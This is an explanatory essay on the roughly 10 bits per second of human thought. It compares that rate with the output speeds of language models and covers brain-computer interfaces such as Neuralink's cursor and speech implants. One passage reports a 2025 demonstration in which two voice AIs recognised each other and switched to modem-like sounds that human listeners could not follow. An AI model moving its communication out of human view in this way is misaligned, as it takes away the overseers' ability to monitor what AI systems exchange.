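The figure for recognising objects comes from a half-second glimpse of 16 line drawings, after which most participants could name two. If each drawing shows one of a thousand familiar things, it carries about 10 bits, so recognising two in half a second works out to about 40 bits per second. This rate covers only a short burst and leaves out the time people needed to name what they had seen.

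The Tetris figure looks too low. A piece can go in up to 36 places, which is about 5 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, so their rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say many of their numbers are probably reliable only to within a factor of two. The safest reading of "10 bits per second" is somewhere between 5 and 50.

The oldest evidence comes from the laboratory. In 1952 William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the choices added about the same delay. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* points out that this implies people gain information at a constant rate however hard the choice is. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment and found a rate of about 5 bits per second, or 200 milliseconds per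 extra bit.

The measured rate depends on the experiment. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable the stimuli were and how long people saw them. From the changes in accuracy, they estimated that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits per second. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), each extra bit added just 32 milliseconds to people's reaction times, which is equivalent to about 31 bits per second if the fixed delay in every reaction is excluded.

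### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister compare these rates with what the senses can deliver. They start with a cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use in daylight. Its voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can signal roughly 100 distinct levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives its capacity:

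20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The roughly six million cones in one eye could together carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the 10 bits per second of behaviour. They call the result, 100 million, the "sifting number". For every bit that affects what a person does, the eye could have taken in about 100 million.

This ratio compares a capacity with a throughput, as Musk's did. The cones would carry 1.6 billion bits per second only if each received an unpredictable signal different from its neighbours'. In a real scene, neighbouring cones usually receive much the same light. The ratio also depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and if each carried 50 spikes a second at two bits a spike, the total would be 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pigs that suggest about 10 million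 bits per second for a human eye. With that figure the ratio is a million, a hundredth of the original, which is still a lot of filtering.

Sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but many people find such a low figure for perception hard to believe because they seem to see a whole scene in detail. The rest of the scene seems sharp because anyone who wonders about a detail looks straight at it. To show how narrow the sharp area is, Zheng and Meister suggest fixing your eye on one letter of a page and counting how many letters you can recognise on either side.

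They also discuss an artist who paints whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, without a mistake, he would have taken in 10,000 bits during a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits per second.

If people can take in and remember at most 10 bits per second, a lifetime's learning would fit in just under 4 gigabytes. A century lasts about 3.2 billion seconds, so a person who perceived at this rate day and night would collect 32 billion bits. At the card champion's 17.7 bits per second, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. The brain has room for far more. Zheng and Meister multiply its roughly 10¹⁴ connections by 5 bits each and get about 50 terabytes, though they consider this a vast overestimate of what it needs to store.

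Xie and Alanwar repeat the computer scientist Yann LeCun's much higher estimate that a four-year-old has already taken in about a million gigabytes through the eyes. LeCun counts what reaches the brain, whereas Zheng and Meister count what a person could notice and later reproduce. The 4-gigabyte figure is therefore right only if people learn very little without noticing.

Zheng and Meister defend it with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. They saw edge orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual wiring adapted. But even a perfect adjustment would have taught them only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument is convincing for edges, because the same simple statistics apply all over the scene, but less so for learning to recognise a friend's walk or catch a ball, which people also do without being able to say what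 they have learned.

### Four items and one decision at a time

People can also hold only a few items in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* gives the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of seven, plus or minus two, but Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is about four. In ordinary memory tests, people silently repeat the list and group the items. When experimenters prevent this, most people remember three to five.

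In one common experiment, several coloured squares appear for a fraction of a second and vanish. About a second later one of them comes back, and the participant has to say whether its colour has changed. People make few mistakes with up to three or four squares, and more and more beyond that. Cowan used a simple formula to allow for guessing:

K = N × (H − F)

*N* is the number of squares, *H* is the share of changes that the person reports, and *F* is the share of unchanged squares that the person wrongly reports as changed. Someone who sees eight squares and has an *H* of 70% and an *F* of 20% has remembered 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 of them.

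An item can hold a lot of information. The digits 191419391989 are twelve items to someone who reads them singly and three to someone who sees three dates. Chess masters remember positions in the same way, as groups of pieces that they recognize and novices don't. Expertise lets each item hold more without adding many more items, so it helps people keep up with a machine in a subject they know. It helps much less if the machine's work doesn't fit any pattern they have learned.

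Another limit appears when people make two decisions close together. Suppose a participant must press a key with the left hand to show whether a tone is high or low, and a key with the right hand to show which of two letters has appeared. Both responses take their normal time if the letter comes a second after the tone, but the response to the letter is much slower if the gap is a twentieth of a second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister treat it as evidence that the central part of thinking handles one task at a time.

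The psychologist Harold Pashler proposed that people can perceive one thing while acting on another, but can make only one choice at a time. Suppose that each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 200 to decide and 100 to carry out, so that either alone takes 400. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone:

1. At 150 milliseconds, the participant has finished perceiving the letter but is still deciding about the tone.
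2. At 300 milliseconds, the decision about the tone is complete, and the one about the letter can begin.
3. At 600 milliseconds, the participant presses the key for the letter, 550 milliseconds after it appeared.

The wait adds 150 milliseconds, so a driver at 30 metres a second travels another 4.5 metres before braking. Practice can shorten the wait a great deal, at least in simple tasks. Someone supervising two machines must also make decisions one at a time when both machines need one at once. If the first decision takes minutes, the second machine waits for minutes.

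### A language model on the same scale

Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often part of a word. A common rule of thumb is four characters per token in English. At 100 tokens per second, with the same one bit per character as for the typist, one copy of a model emits

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

which is 40 times the typist's rate. A different estimate of the information in English would change both figures equally and leave the ratio alone.

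A speed of 100 tokens per second is realistic for a large model today. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, at about 97, and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's largest model. Smaller models can be much faster. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reported 848 tokens per second for a single session of that model, up from 596 about a month earlier.

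| Person or model | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|
| Average typist | 4 |
| Expert typist | 10 |
| Reader of non-fiction, 238 words a minute | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 312 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 390 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fastest session | about 3,400 |

Even someone who only wants to read what a model writes can fall behind. At 45 characters per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, a person reads one page while a model running at 100 tokens per second writes nine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would write about 75 in that time.

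These figures understate the difference in some ways. They describe one session, but a company can run many copies of a model at once. They also leave out reading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 accepts up to a million tokens of text at a time, and a person reading 238 words a minute would need about 56 hours without a break to read that much.

Machines also do not have to use English with each other. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. In the video game StarCraft, tournament organisers let programs play against people only after limiting them to a rate of actions that people can sustain.

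The comparison also overstates the machine's speed in one respect. Zheng and Meister count only information that matters to the task, but much of what a model writes doesn't, and many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model spends 2,000 tokens on a yes/no question, it emits about 8,000 bits of text in 20 seconds, but the answer carries at most one bit. Its throughput on the task is therefore at most 0.05 bits per second. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* also ranks models by time per task, which is a better guide to how quickly a model gets work done.

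### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the figure omits most of what the nervous system does. People stand, walk and recover from a stumble without thinking about it, and he told The New York Times that including those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help control movement unconsciously and that this control accounts for most human throughput.

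In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates that describing a person's basic posture alone would take about 465 bits per second. Angle works for Paradromics, a brain-implant company that would benefit if people had more to transmit, but it is easy to believe that a moving body needs more than 10 bits per second.

The objection shows that the figure of 10 bits per second doesn't cover the whole nervous system. It matters less for whether people can keep pace with machine intelligence, because people can't use the circuits that keep them upright to read faster. Sauerbrei himself called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Unconscious processing matters more in comparisons with robots, where skill at moving over rough ground is part of the performance.

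People may also think faster than they can act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements all come from natural bodies doing fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head. Zheng and Meister's best counterargument uses the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked one of about 2²⁰ things, or roughly a million, in the few seconds allowed for thinking of one. That is 20 bits, or at most 10 bits per second. But this calculation counts only the thing the player settled on, not any others she considered and rejected.

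Jiang also explains how such a low rate can produce such rich behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides to turn a face, and practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism take care of the details. Similarly, when a barista asks a regular customer "The usual?", both know exactly which drink it refers to. A few bits can direct a great deal of activity when existing skills, shared knowledge or mechanisms supply the rest, and this also applies to instructions for machines.

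Whether bits measure the value of a thought is a long-standing question. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce asked why information theory is "not very applicable to psychological problems", and *The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (2012) describes his question as still unanswered. One difficulty is that the theory considers the number of alternatives and how likely each is, but ignores how they relate to one another, which affects how people respond. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, the experimenters arranged some sequences so that every step carried the same number of bits, and people still reacted faster to some steps than to others.

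The measure also doesn't count the work behind a choice. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes and finds the only winning move has a throughput of less than a hundredth of a bit per second. If a beginner plays the same move on a whim after one second, her throughput is 600 times as high.

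## Why is human thought slow, and did evolution fix the limit?

Only animals that move about have nervous systems, and the earliest ones probably used theirs to steer towards food and away from predators. Zheng and Meister suggest that people still think with circuits of this kind. They imagine an early sea creature following the smell of something rotting. It can smell only the water around it and swim in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for a brain that follows two trails at once. If the same circuits later came to handle abstract problems, people would have inherited the limit of one train of thought at a time.

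The restriction is a disadvantage. At a party, people can follow only one conversation through the noise, even though the other twenty may be more interesting. Even chess grandmasters examine one line of moves at a time, although a player who could examine fifty at once would play far better. Zheng and Meister think people survived with such a slow mind because their surroundings were slow too. Ten bits per second was enough for emergencies and more than enough the rest of the time. Slowness can become dangerous in faster surroundings, as it does for a snail crossing a motorway.

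The evidence for this history is thin. Parts of the cerebellum, best known for controlling movement, work with the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in goals and planning. Memory champions typically imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each item somewhere along the route. Both facts suggest people use navigation circuits to think, but neither shows that navigation made thought serial. An animal following a smell also has to watch for predators, so some ability to do two things at once would have been useful from the start.

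### Billions of neurons, one train of thought

Zheng and Meister acknowledge that nobody knows what in the brain imposes the limit. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause, since a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, carries roughly 10 bits per second, the same as the measured throughput of the whole person. Such a neuron fires a few times a second, and each firing carries about two bits.

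Making a decision doesn't seem to take many neurons either. The neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang simulated a decision circuit of only 2,000 neurons that reproduces many results from experiments on monkeys. The prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons, enough for half a million such circuits or for 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can fly, find food, court and fight.

Zheng and Meister reject the common explanation that human thought is slow because neurons are unreliable, which would force the brain to average over many of them or keep plenty of spares. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the monkey can. A small stroke can also blind a patch of the visual field, which would not happen if spare neurons were ready to take over.

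Wang's circuit makes only one kind of choice, but a person can follow an instruction she has never heard before, such as to press the right-hand key whenever a red square appears. *The Brain's Router* describes this flexibility as the slow part. Most of the brain's processors work in parallel, but linking them into a new chain takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per step. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that, because people switch between thousands of small tasks a day (making tea involves 45 of them), the brain may need its billions of neurons to send the right information to the right place each time. They also wonder whether the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of small modules, each dedicated to one such task, though they call this idea very speculative.

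*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) explains why flexible thinking might have to be serial, without appealing to the evolution of early sea animals. Suppose a network learns to name the objects in pictures and then to sort them. If it uses the same internal description for both tasks, it learns the second one faster. But it cannot then name a cup while sorting a spoon, because one description would have to represent both objects. With separate descriptions it could do both at once, but it would have to learn a description for each task. On this view, as *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) argues, people do one thing at a time to stop their tasks interfering with each other, not because the brain's control system is the bottleneck.

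Artificial networks have the same difficulty. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the trade-off in deep networks and showed that how a network was trained determined whether it shared its descriptions between tasks. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) found that AI models that handle both pictures and text could describe complicated photographs but made surprising mistakes when counting the objects in them, much as people do when they get only a glimpse. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) suggests a remedy: having the model point to the objects one after another, as a person would.

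These models did not evolve from animals that followed smells through the sea, so navigation probably doesn't fully explain the bottleneck. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) goes further and treats the bottleneck as part of what symbolic thought is in the human brain, rather than a fault that engineers might remove. That seems too strong, because psychologists still disagree about whether the bottleneck is strictly serial. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes a rival theory in which two decisions are made at the same time but share a capacity, which slows both.

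People may think one thing at a time because they reuse what they know, and evidence from artificial networks makes this explanation more likely than an accident of ancestry. Both could be partly true. A brain redesigned to follow several trains of thought at once would learn more slowly if reuse is the reason, but might lose nothing if ancestry is. A company that runs a language model does not have to choose between learning quickly and doing several tasks at once, because it can give each task its own copy of the model.

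### Wiring, energy and noise

A brain restricted to one thought at a time might still think each one faster, but physics makes this difficult. Signals between neurons travel along thin fibres called axons, and thicker axons carry them faster. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but increases signal speed by only about 40%. Speed therefore increases roughly as the square root of width, so an axon has to be about four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast.

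This is also why enlarging a brain doesn't simply make it faster. If a brain doubled in length, breadth and height, signals would have to travel twice as far, so by Balasubramanian's rule every axon would have to be four times as thick to deliver them in the same time. Each axon would be twice as long with sixteen times the cross-section, and would take up 32 times the space in a skull with only eight times the room.

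Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to make up for the distance, so signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Neurons in larger brains are also bigger, further apart and less well connected. Cows, for example, don't seem any cleverer than mice, although their brains are more than a hundred times as big. Primates do better because most of their neurons stay small even in larger brains. People have 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms of brain, while a rodent with the same number would need a brain of 45 kilograms.

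Energy is also limited. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest (65% in newborns), and communication accounts for four-fifths of the cortex's energy use. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that people could support such a brain only because their ancestors learned to cook, which let them get far more energy from their food.

Thinner axons would save space and energy, but they would be too noisy. A neuron fires when tiny gates in its surface, called ion channels, open and let charged particles through. The gates are so small that heat alone can open them, so a neuron relies on many of them opening together. A thin axon has few gates, and at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that the thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire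 about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Zheng and Meister were describing how precise existing neurons are, so their account is compatible with this limit on how small neurons could be.

Computer chips work under very different limits:

| | Human brain | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest parts | 150–200 nanometres (axon width) | 14 nanometres in about 2015 (transistor features) |
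| Number of parts | 86 billion neurons, about 10¹⁴ connections | 114 billion transistors in the best circuits of 2022 |
| Rate of operation | A few signals per neuron per second on average | A few billion clock ticks per second |
| Speed of signals | About 120 metres per second at most | A large fraction of the speed of light, between chips |
| Power | About 20 watts | Several hundred watts for a large AI chip |

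The table shows that chips are much faster than brains and that brains use much less energy. It doesn't show that one chip equals one brain, because a neuron has over a thousand connections on average and does much more than a transistor. Engineers who reach a limit can change materials or start again with a new design, whereas evolution can only modify animals that already exist. Laughlin expects diminishing returns for brains rather than a hard limit.

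None of this explains the limit of 10 bits per second. The optic nerve is made of the same sort of fibres and has the same physical limits, yet it can carry perhaps ten million times as much. Physics makes it hard to speed up the whole brain, but the slowness of deliberate thought must come mostly from how the brain is organised.

### Time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argues that much of what makes human intelligence distinctive is a way of coping with its limits. People have limited time to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy what is in one brain into another.

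A human life lasts less than a million hours, and people have to learn some things much faster than that. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing them all. People therefore start with built-in tendencies to draw the right conclusions from little evidence. Griffiths compares evolution to the "pre-training" that a machine gets on a lot of data before it learns a particular task. Machines can learn from more data than people can. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, and a person speaking 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words.

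Because people have only one brain to compute with, they break problems into parts. The fastest human methods for solving a Rubik's cube, which fit in a booklet, take about 50 moves and reach intermediate goals on the way, such as completing one side. A computer with a gigantic table of solutions can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer, but the table has no structure that a person could learn.

Griffiths describes this economy with a formula from AI research, in which a sensible thinker chooses how to think so as to maximise

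(expected value of the action chosen after thinking) − (cost of the thinking)

A driver who sees brake lights ahead might find a better lane if she thought for another second, but at 30 metres per second her car would be 30 metres closer by then, so she is right to brake at once. If a machine that thinks a thousand times faster were driving, the car would travel only three centimetres during the same thinking, and the machine would be right to consider the other lanes. Many human shortcuts are good decisions for a slow thinker, but a faster thinker would make some decisions differently as well as sooner.

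People cannot copy brains, so they need language and teaching to share what they learn. A company can copy what one machine has learned to a thousand others, or have a thousand machines gather experience at once and combine the results. Machines escape this limit more completely than the limits on computation and data, but only when they share a design. Two different language models usually have to exchange text, as people do. More computation costs money, and more data helps only where the data exist. Particle physicists have few measurements of some events, and a program that must learn a new user's habits in an afternoon is nearly as short of time as a person.

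### Do people expect straight lines?

Kurzweil thinks evolution also left people with poor intuitions about the future. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a thousand years ago, someone who saw an animal approaching made a linear prediction of where it would be, and that this habit is "hard-wired". Linear prediction works for animals but not for computers, which improve by doubling. Thirty steps of one make 30, while thirty doublings make about a billion.

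Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who extend an exponential series by intuition guess far too low. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. The index multiplies by about 2.7 (the number *e*) each year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

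Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised the guesses in a formula. If a series really multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people extend it as if it multiplied by only *αe*^(*βb*). The number *α* is usually close to 1, and *β* measures how much of the growth rate a person takes into account. It was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers, and 0.04 for those who saw a graph. In the example *b* is 1, so with *α* equal to 1 the guess for 1980 would be

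148 × (*e*^0.2)⁵ ≈ 402

which is too low by a factor of 55. With a graph it would be about 181.

Kurzweil's word "linear" doesn't quite describe these guesses. The index rose by 93 in the last year, and adding 93 for each of the next five years gives 613, which is still higher than the typical guess. Timmers and Wagenaar then tried series that shrink, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. A straight line through the last two numbers would fall below zero within a year. Yet the best quarter of the students they tested were about right, and the median student took account of more than half the rate of change. People evidently notice ratios as well as differences, but give the ratios too little weight when the numbers are rising.

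Efforts to correct people's underestimation of exponential growth have had mixed results. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that extra data did not improve forecasts. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate Covid-19 case numbers for the past five days. On average they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In a second group, a three-sentence warning about the mistake reduced it. In a third study, participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated it at three-day intervals gave final answers 173% higher than those who answered straight away.

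The wording of a growth rate affects people's estimates about as much as instruction does. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read that infections were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct forecast was about a million infections. The median guess was 15,000 in the group given the daily rate and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time. In the first group, 90% of people guessed too low, compared with 67% in the second. Someone who reads that the length of task AI models can complete grows 3.6-fold a year may therefore understand the growth better by thinking of it as doubling every six and a half months.

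Logarithmic graphs, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, can also help. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023), students made better predictions from them but misread the current values more often. A short lesson reduced both kinds of error. Language and computer science students did equally well before the lesson, but those with more background in mathematics learned more from it. A calculator fixes only the arithmetic, and people still don't notice their mistakes. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

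These experiments show that adults underestimate exponential growth, but they don't show that evolution is responsible. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite research which found that adults with a formal Western education tend to space numbers evenly along a line, so schooling may contribute to the bias. A few sentences of instruction can weaken the bias, which is evidence against calling it "hard-wired".

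### Writing, mathematics and institutions

Logarithms helped people get round the limits of their brains without any change in their genes. John Napier published them in 1614, and they let astronomers replace long multiplications with additions. Writing does something similar for memory. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, because the working is too long to remember. Writing it down leaves only two digits and a number to carry in mind at each step, which fits within a memory of about four items.

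Griffiths sees culture as the way humans cope with limited communication. Specialists can learn from more examples in their own field than a generalist could. Teachers choose the most useful examples, so pupils waste less time. A Go player can study games played over many generations, not just in her own lifetime. Scientific journals let researchers rely on experiments they could never have done themselves.

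He also shows how a population can reason better than any of its members. Suppose each person believes one explanation of some fact, and young people are more likely to learn from someone whose explanation fits the latest evidence. Over many generations, the share of people who believe each explanation comes to approximate the probability an ideal reasoner would give it, even though nobody has compared them all. Computer scientists use the same procedure, called a particle filter. The model leaves out that real people also copy the rich and famous.

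Hawking's argument that slow biological evolution holds people back overlooks the knowledge people inherit from others. A modern engineer probably doesn't think faster than a Roman one, but she can design bridges that he could not. Her evolved brain limits how quickly she can take in each idea, but the value of those ideas depends on what others have worked out and written down.

Culture does less to help people keep pace with machines, however, because machines can train on the same books. A company can also copy a trained model in minutes, whereas every child has to start from the beginning and learn at human speed. Between 2019 and the start of 2026, less time than a child spends at school, the best AI models went from completing tasks that take a person two seconds to completing tasks that take a person about five hours.

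## Would a direct link between brain and computer remove the bottleneck?

Elon Musk hopes to help people keep pace without making the brain itself any faster. He wants to connect it to computers through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals into it, without using muscles or senses. In the September 2026 interview that 每经网 reported, which he gave to the Chinese state television channel CCTV Finance, his argument ran roughly like this:

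1. People express at most about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions.
2. Even a friendly AI therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for people to tell it what they want.
3. A direct link to the brain would let people communicate much faster.
4. Faster communication would bring what machines do closer to what people want, which would improve alignment.

Step 3 works only if people have more to say than they can speak or type. Musk argued that they do in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024). He said that a speaker has to compress a rich idea into a few syllables and hope that the listener reconstructs something similar. He also said that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, which is about right. Someone who says 16,000 words a day, a common estimate, produces some 80,000 bits at one bit per character, and a day has 86,400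 seconds. But saying 16,000 words takes only 100 minutes at a comfortable pace. The average is low mostly because people are silent for the other 22 hours, and a faster link wouldn't change that.

Step 1 exaggerates the gap by comparing the channel capacity of computers with the throughput of humans. Claude Opus 5.5's throughput when writing English is only about four times Musk's figure for people, and the cones of one eye have a capacity of about a six-hundredth of a trillion bits per second. Machines have a large advantage, but the ratio of ten billion to one doesn't measure it.

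### From neurons to a moving cursor

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed below the neck in an accident at a lake, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Before that, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh could then move a cursor by thinking about where he wanted it to go.

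An implant of this kind works in four steps:

1. Neurons signal in brief electrical pulses, and each electrode picks up the pulses of the neurons next to it.
2. Software counts the pulses many times a second.
3. During calibration, the user tries to move the cursor to targets whose positions the software already has. The software finds which counts go with which directions.
4. In ordinary use, it works backwards from new counts to the movement the user intends. This part of the software is the decoder.

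Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when the user tries to move right and five times when she tries to move left, and another does the same for up and down. If both are firing fast, she is probably trying to move up and to the right. Single neurons fire too erratically for a decoder to work well with only two, so a real one combines many.

Researchers usually score cursor control by asking the user to hit one target after another on a grid. A common formula is

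bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (right selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where *N* is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits. A user who made 70 right selections and one wrong one in a minute would score 9.8 × 69 ÷ 60, or about 11.3 bits per second.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a new record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that six participants set personal bests, three of them beat the company's earlier record of 10.39 bits per second, and one reached 11.32. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for able-bodied people using a mouse. Laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Рекорд мозга.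 Neuralink заявила*, so small differences between their results mean little. The best implant users now seem to control a cursor about as well as people who use their hands.

The announcement may matter more for reliability than for speed. The signals an electrode picks up drift from day to day, so a decoder gradually stops working. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on recalibration. Neuralink had collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trials, mostly with no note of what the user was trying to do. It trained software to find patterns that recur in these recordings, much as a language model learns from unlabelled text, and passed the more stable patterns on to the decoder. Some participants then needed only about ten minutes of calibration a week. Several decoders worked for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked some 20 months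 after its calibration. For comparison, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes an academic project that trained on 2,000 hours.

Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps directly to the object the decoder identifies as the user's target. A hand cannot do this, so copying the hand may not be the best way to design an implant. The user still has to decide which object she wants, and the jump saves only the cursor's travel time.

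### From attempted speech to words

A cursor moves in two dimensions, but a speaker can say anything. In a speech implant, the electrodes sit in areas that control the lips, tongue and voice. The user tries to speak, and the decoder estimates from moment to moment which speech sounds she is attempting. A language model then picks the sentence for which this product is largest:

(probability of these signals if she meant the sentence) × (probability of the sentence in English)

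If she asks for a cup of tea, the signals may fit "a cup of key" slightly better, because the two words differ in only one sound. But "a cup of tea" is thousands of times more likely in English, so the system writes "tea". Some of the information in the output comes from the language model, not her brain.

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that a person with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of words wrong. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) notes that Neuralink didn't say whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the person was reading a prepared text. It also gives two results from 2023: 62 words a minute at Stanford and 78 at the University of California, San Francisco. Zheng and Meister describe an implant that decodes imagined handwriting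 at 90 characters a minute.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, by implant | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typist | 51 | about 4 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink implant (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco implant (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
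| English narration at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

Speech implants have become much more accurate since 2023, but hardly any faster. Stanford's system got 23.8% of words wrong, compared with about 6% for Neuralink's with a vocabulary of the same size. The best implants are faster than an average typist and reach about half the speed of ordinary talk. They can give people who have lost their voices back most of their ability to converse, but would slow down anyone who can still speak.

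In the longest trial, a man with ALS used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for 19 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the man worked full time with it and needed no researchers present. According to 江流川, he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced more than 180,000 sentences, or about 47 an hour. This average does not measure the implant's speed, because he presumably spent most of those hours as other people spend a working day, reading, listening and thinking about what to say next.

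### Are the fingers or the thoughts too slow?

Zheng and Meister think that Musk has misjudged where the bottleneck is. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, so he could "just use a telephone". They call his mistake the "Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, but only one at a time. Because all of them are available, she feels as though they are all waiting to get out.

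The cursor record fits this prediction well. The best participant reached 11.32 bits per second, within the 10 to 12 that Zheng and Meister give for the fastest arm movements in laboratory tasks. But it doesn't prove them right, because nobody knows whether the participant's decisions or the decoder set the limit. Only a device with spare capacity could settle that. *Think Fast*, from the implant maker Paradromics, reports that the company's device carried more than 200 bits per second on a new benchmark for comparing implants. That figure measures how fast the device can transmit, not how fast a person can decide what to say. Zheng and Meister would be right if people with such an implant levelled off near 10 bits per second in everyday tasks, while a rate of 100 would support Musk's view.

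In 2024, Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants might carry a million bits per second in five years. Reaching that rate by 2029 would require an 88,000-fold improvement on the current record, which has just risen by 9%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* that he concedes present devices fall far short of the link he has in mind.

He has even suggested why a faster link might disappoint. Compressing an idea into a few words forces people to work out what is essential, and he thought it "highly probable" that people with a higher data rate would become more verbose. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte. A phone app that only displays a greeting now takes up several megabytes. In Kurzweil's terms, people might send many more bits without much more order.

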